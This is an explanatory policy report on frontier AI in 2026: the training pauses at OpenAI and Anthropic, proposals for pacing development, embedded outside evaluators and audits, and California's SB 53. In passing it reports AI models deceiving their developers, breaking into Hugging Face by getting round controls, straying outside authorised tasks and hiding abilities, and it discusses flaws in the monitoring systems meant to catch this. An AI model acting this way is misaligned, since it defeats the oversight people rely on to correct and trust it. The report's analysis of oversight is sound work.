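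Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that training restarted on 1 October, so the wider pause lasted at most 11 days. Since the July accident, OpenAI had been using AI agents to attack its own training environments, and the agents had found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave models limited internet access. OpenAI says it has patched its software and tightened its network restrictions. It now trains frontier models with no live internet access and plans to continue until better safeguards, which it has not specified, justify more access.

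With that many security weaknesses, OpenAI had good commercial reasons to stop. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and frightened customers, so the September pause is fairly weak evidence that the company will put safety ahead of its own interests.

On 28 September, while training was still paused, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, a few weeks after it had planned to release the shelved model. Shelving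 GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost more than either training pause, because OpenAI had already paid to develop a model it then couldn't sell.

### Anthropic's proposals

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how this happens and how to prevent it. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

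He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, the one step a company can take alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was right, according to the Financial Express article *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

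In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but didn't think the AI industry could restrain itself. Karpf pointed out that Amodei, despite his concern, had not delayed Anthropic's stock market listing, which raised $81 billion in November. The criticism has some force because Anthropic can spend that money on faster development, though postponing the listing would not have slowed research directly.

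### The delay of at least six weeks

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would continue if the company was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

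In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. It listed the delay among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argued that Anthropic had disclosed the same fact first as a risk and then, after the listing, as safety leadership.

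The prospectus also makes the delay more credible, because companies can face legal claims over false statements to investors. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something. But the warning and Anthropic's huge commitments to its suppliers show why the company would find it hard to slow down alone for much longer.

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. That may have had little to do with the delay, since the shares were joining widely followed indexes that day and index funds had to buy them. Still, there was no sign that investors thought a six-week delay would do much damage.

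Anthropic took other steps at the same time. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. It is holding back the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If that lasts, it could matter more than the six-week pause.

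The delay is small compared with how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old pace.

### Why six weeks might buy only two or three days

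The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of the six-week delay using its model of how AI will speed up AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6 per cent of its length. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

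The figure is so low because the delay applies to one training run while other research and development continues. Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, improve their methods and use existing models to help, then apply what they learn when pretraining begins in January.

A repeated delay has more effect in the project's model, because companies have to wait again after every new AI model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model to test a rule that companies must wait before using each new AI model for AI research. A 14-day wait postponed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait postponed it by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

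| Measure | Estimated effect in the AI Futures Project's model |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

All of these pauses were much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. His essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend the period.

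The estimates depend on assumptions about how AI will automate research, which nobody has yet fully observed. Lifland also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, so a low figure suits his argument, though he said the true effect was probably a little larger. More importantly, the figure of 2 to 3 days measures only how much later the danger arrives. Anthropic chose the delay mainly to make its next model better aligned and harder to steal. Thieves who copied the model could remove its safeguards, so six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

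### What a joint slowdown would need

If only one company pauses, its nearest rival determines when a dangerous capability first arrives. Suppose Anthropic is a month ahead of that rival and pauses all its work for six weeks. The rival then reaches the capability about two weeks before Anthropic, and the pause has delayed its arrival by only a month. If the two companies had been level, there would have been no delay. In the hypothetical race, the company that waits alone also loses most of its earnings.

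Amodei replies that companies copy good behaviour. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Altman's promise to admit evaluators fits this pattern. But a company can copy an evaluation programme without falling behind its competitors, whereas it might fall behind if it copied a long pause.

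The 1,224 employees who signed the July petition were worried about this problem and asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI research, not for an immediate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought this was why so many people with different views could sign. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the petition, which was easy because it didn't commit them to anything.

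Each company would have to verify that the others had really stopped. At present, outsiders cannot check even Anthropic's delay because, as Tech Trenches complained, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training start in January. The 14-day rule is also hard to check because it exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts. Placing outside evaluators in each company could help with both problems. Amodei expects voluntary standards to work better with such evaluators, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

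The companies would also have to agree on what to measure. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. A lower score generally means a more capable model, so companies would agree not to go below a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI better. Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and that the limit would miss advances made after pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) added that companies could game the limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would be worse at predicting ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. The paper concluded that the limit would be useful but favored other ways of slowing down, such as a cap on the computing power that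 companies may use for AI research.

A slowdown confined to the United States could let Chinese companies catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American companies. For example, they train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have shown to work. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait for new models to learn from, so the gap might not change much. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

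Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If so, an agreement with China is probably necessary. The two estimates are compatible, because the United States might be able to slow down alone for some months but not for several years. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the two countries pause frontier research together for a couple of years, with checks against cheating. A Semafor columnist wrote in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* that parts of the plan read like a fairy tale, because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and self-interest.

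Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. His answer would show how much of his objection is about China.

Competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then tend to pay more or wait longer. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to delay their next models until the summer, regulators might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel, even if the companies had good reasons. Amodei has said only that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. An agreement on how to test models would probably be easier to defend than one on when to release them. Congress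 could remove most of the difficulty by ordering a slowdown or by exempting safety agreements from the law.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have internal teams and outside auditors check the controls, and give an independent board committee oversight of the results. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. None of these controls limits how fast a company may develop AI.

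On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even a much stricter text would not have covered the two countries that matter most or two of the largest AI developers.

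### How much the companies gave up

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced in August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | At most 11 days in September and October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
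| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November |

These decisions set the companies back. OpenAI abandoned a training run and lost a product it had planned to sell. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's September pause, because no accident forced Anthropic to act. Its decision to hold back Mythos is stronger evidence still. In October Amodei wrote that this had probably lost Anthropic a significant chunk of a lead of several months. Outsiders cannot check his estimate, but four months is a long time in this industry.

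Most of the pauses were short, as the sceptics say, and the companies could have ended them whenever they liked. Anthropic also kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a statement saying OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. According to Tech Trenches, they gave no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement.

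The pauses suggest that companies will give up weeks of progress, and occasionally months, when they think a danger is close. They do not show that a company would stay paused while a competitor pulled ahead. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz objects that he has not explained why he expects to recognise when that is the case. Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

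Anthropic has to decide in January whether its security and alignment are good enough to start training. Continuing to wait while a rival released a better model would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the original six-week pause.

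## Outside evaluators who work with the companies' permission

Third-party evaluators test a company's models or inspect its safety practices. An independent evaluator working inside Anthropic, for example, could check whether the company had really delayed a training run. Several evaluators now work with OpenAI and Anthropic, which invite them in and largely decide what they may see and publish.

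### Testing a model and auditing a company

Evaluators test a model by giving it questions or staged situations and studying what it does. Some tests measure an ability, such as hacking, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), companies can go through several rounds of testing and fixing before deciding whether to release a model.

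Outsiders sometimes find problems that a company's own staff missed. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, but later worked out that they could.

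An audit covers the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as using deep access to non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. A test might show whether a model can help someone make a virus. An auditor would also check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, who read the results, and whether anyone cut the testing short to meet a launch date. OpenAI had not released the models that broke into Hugging Face, so tests of its public products would have missed the problem, but an audit of its internal practices might have caught it.

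Both methods have serious limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that test results may mean little outside the exact settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are less accurate for groups of agents than for single models.

Auditors of frontier AI also lack a settled standard like the accounting rules that financial auditors use, so they have to help create one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that others could verify or refute. There is also no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

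### Four evaluators and who pays them

METR, a Californian nonprofit, takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, from the French edition of Tom's Hardware, reports that its donors include individuals, philanthropic organisations and the UK AI Security Institute. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, has since helped to oversee both Anthropic and OpenAI.

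METR negotiates its access with each company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR could tell readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

Apollo Research, a London organisation that started with philanthropic grants, studies whether models deceive their developers. In November 2026 it agreed to place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's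 employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, which test models under voluntary agreements with the companies. CAISI has assessed OpenAI's models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and got early access to ChatGPT Agent. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding problems that developers fixed before release. They also note that the public rarely sees the contracts behind such assessments, so it is hard to know whether either institute could publish a damaging finding over a company's objection.

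None of the four can stop a company from releasing a model.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

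The evaluators found several weaknesses in the system and described them to OpenAI in a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal those redactions on their own authority. METR had more freedom on this point in its four-company study earlier in the year. Both groups said they expected more openness in future.

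OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. In October, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says the review's findings helped strengthen its safeguards, but it is hard to tell how much of this expansion the review caused, because OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a broader second review, but the two sides have not yet settled its scope.

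The review seems to have worked well as private advice, because OpenAI learned of new problems from people with the time and access to look for them. But to decide whether to trust the monitoring system, the public has only a summary that OpenAI was allowed to redact and OpenAI's word that it has fixed the flaws.

### Evaluators placed inside the company

In September, Amodei promised to admit "embedded" evaluators to Anthropic. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who work for an authority that can order a bank to change, nonprofit evaluators can only advise and publish.

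On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

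The companies found it harder to give up control over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

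On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. The company cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

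Anthropic plans three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third, which so far only METR has, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

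METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since a competitor would want a description of how AI speeds up research. METR could at least tell readers that the evidence was missing and describe it in general terms, which it could not have done under its summer agreement with OpenAI.

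Under some pressure, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI that week, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control".

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell well short of Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR had proposed a much broader survey, but its first project covers one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to study the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, although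 such checks were one of the main reasons for having embedded evaluators.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Two escorted researchers for three weeks | A broad summary; the evaluators could not disclose redactions themselves |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | No approval needed; METR can challenge redactions publicly |
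| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six people for four months on agreed questions | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a Risk Report | Anthropic must approve |

### The January 2026 proposal for audits

Brundage and colleagues propose a more systematic approach than these separate agreements. They define four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can see how much an audit's authors accepted without verification.

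| Level | What the auditors do | Can anyone do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rely heavily on what the company tells them, and mainly assess a particular system | Yes; it matches the best current practice |
| 2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | It is a near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and check more claims directly | Not yet |
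| 4 | Check enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Suppose a company claims that it monitors all its internal AI agents. An auditor at the first level might test the monitor and accept the company's list of where it runs. At the second level, the auditor might compare that list with internal records and question the engineers. At the fourth, the auditor would also have to establish that the company had not hidden agents or falsified the records, and nobody yet knows how to verify this reliably at a frontier company.

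Auditors get more access at higher levels. This can include the insides of the models, the training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, minutes of its decisions, and staff interviews. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors might work on site under strict confidentiality agreements, or an AI system might summarise documents that no auditor could read directly.

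Audit findings would also expire when the facts behind them changed. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was changing it during their visit. Under this rule, much of their assessment would have expired before they published it.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose requiring them to disclose all financial ties to the companies. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. People would have to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Auditors would choose their own measures, and a company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report even if the public saw only a redacted version.

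Some of the proposal's many contributors work for METR and Apollo, which would get more work if companies adopted it. The paper does acknowledge that auditors also need oversight.

### Dependence on the companies

Tom's Hardware reported that some critics compare private AI evaluators with accountants who had conflicts of interest, and think that only government regulation will be enough. Companies usually choose and pay their own accountants. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron's books, also sold the company consulting, so refusing to approve the books would have put both its auditing and consulting income at risk. Enron went bankrupt in 2001, and Andersen collapsed the next year.

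Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid an agency to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and could switch to another if they expected it to give a better rating. In 2011 the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of this, but the agencies also had a financial incentive not to examine the securities too closely.

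Accenture's position is the closest to Andersen's. Anthropic pays it directly, and it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has little incentive to alarm them. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers published a letter arguing that, for an evaluator to be independent, a frontier company should not own or govern it, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on the findings. Goodfire has a different potential conflict. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the offer down.

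METR avoids the problem of payment but still needs the companies to let it in. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is good evidence for this. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because the first data had gaps. After feedback from OpenAI, they changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They stood by their findings, but admitted that their worry about deterring companies from calling in evaluators after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

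Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

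The evaluators have not behaved as if the companies controlled them, though. METR told the public that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, and it published weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring while hoping for more access there. The financial cases suggest that the danger grows over time, as an auditor comes to depend on a client, and most of these arrangements are no more than a few months old.

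### What independence would cost

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, but says that in the long term the money should come from a common pool or from governments. An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence for this kind of change. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe how, for about half the factories in the experiment, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the result doesn't show that central payment alone would be enough. Factory pollution is also much easier to measure than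 a model's tendency to deceive.

The largest companies could easily afford to contribute. Anthropic's $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. But somebody would need legal authority to collect from companies that refused. If a government funded the evaluators instead, it could cut the budget of one whose findings it disliked.

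Waiting periods would shrink an already small supply of experts, because many people who understand frontier training learned it at a frontier company. The companies' wish to protect secrets makes the shortage worse. They have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would reduce leaks but make it harder to compare companies and spread good practice, which are two of the main benefits of auditing according to Brundage and colleagues.

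They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. A nonprofit would set standards with the government's approval and could punish lenient auditors by withdrawing their accreditation. But if its rules lagged behind the technology, audits could become a formality. They would also give auditors a safe harbour, which is legal protection for work done in good faith. If that protection were too broad, people harmed by a bad audit might have nobody to sue.

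Audits cost more at the higher levels, and under a voluntary system only careful companies pay for them. Brundage and colleagues hope that government buyers and insurers will reward audited companies enough to make up for this. In November, Amodei went further and proposed that the law require embedded evaluators. Congress is considering mandatory testing, and others want governments to license private overseers. A legal duty would make evaluators' access much more secure, because a company could no longer end the arrangement when it disliked the findings.

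## California and the European Union: laws built on companies' own rules

California and the European Union have turned some of the AI companies' promises into legal duties. Both require a frontier company to write a safety framework, show it to the public or a regulator, and follow it. The company still decides much of what the framework contains.

Legal scholars call this management-based regulation, and food safety law has used it for decades. A US seafood processor must write its own plan for controlling hazards such as bacteria, because it knows its production line better than any official. The approach suits a technology that changes faster than legislators can rewrite a statute. But a company risks punishment only for breaking its own promises, which gives it a reason to make them vague. A food inspector can reject a poor plan, but California gave nobody that power over safety frameworks.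 The EU gave some of it to the European Commission.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's first attempt was much stricter. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to get an outside audit every year. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic won some amendments and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

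Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill targeted the largest and most expensive models, although a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether anyone used a model in a risky setting. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, meaning evidence about how its abilities are developing, as quoted in a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

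Newsom was right that size is a crude measure of danger, but that can't have been a decisive objection, because the law he signed a year later also applies only to very large models. After the veto he convened a group of experts, whose leaders included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now one of Anthropic's trustees. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's June 2025 report. It differed from the vetoed bill mainly in its requirements, which centered on transparency.

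### What SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

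These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they approach ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds, using outside evaluators, protecting unreleased models from theft, and managing the dangers of models that only their own staff use. SB 53 requires each company to comply with its own framework, but it does not set the thresholds or require a company to use outside evaluators.

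Suppose a company's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons. SB 53 does not require such a test, but once the company has published the promise, skipping the test breaks the law. The company can later delete the promise without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

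With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the dangers from its internal use of models. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about any of this, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

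The duties concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

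Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. It might still count if OpenAI's models deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the law exempts tests designed to bring out that behaviour, and lawyers could argue over whether a hacking test was one. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report the break-in to California, even though it was the best-known AI accident of the year.

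Anthropic supported the bill. Legislators narrowed its incident rules to meet objections from opponents, mainly business groups. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025) listed this and many other concessions.

| | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
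| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can update which developers the law covers | The attorney general | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

The penalty is limited to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the money alone would hardly affect a decision about when to release a model. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the penalty.

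### Protection for employees who report dangers

Employees are often the only people who know that a company has broken a rule. Concern about whether they could speak freely grew in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman apologised after the report. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

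The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them came from activity that was still legal. They asked companies to give up agreements that bar criticism of the companies over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

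SB 53 partly closes this gap in whistleblower protection. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a protected employee from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who reports a danger monthly updates on the company's response. An employee who sues over a violation and wins can recover legal fees.

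SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who noticed a hole in a test environment might not qualify. The law also doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist or a private evaluator such as METR, which is a serious omission now that companies rely on outside evaluators. Whatever the truth about OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October 2026, an employee who wanted to warn an evaluator would have to go to a government office instead to be protected by SB 53.

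### The first allegations under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated High for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

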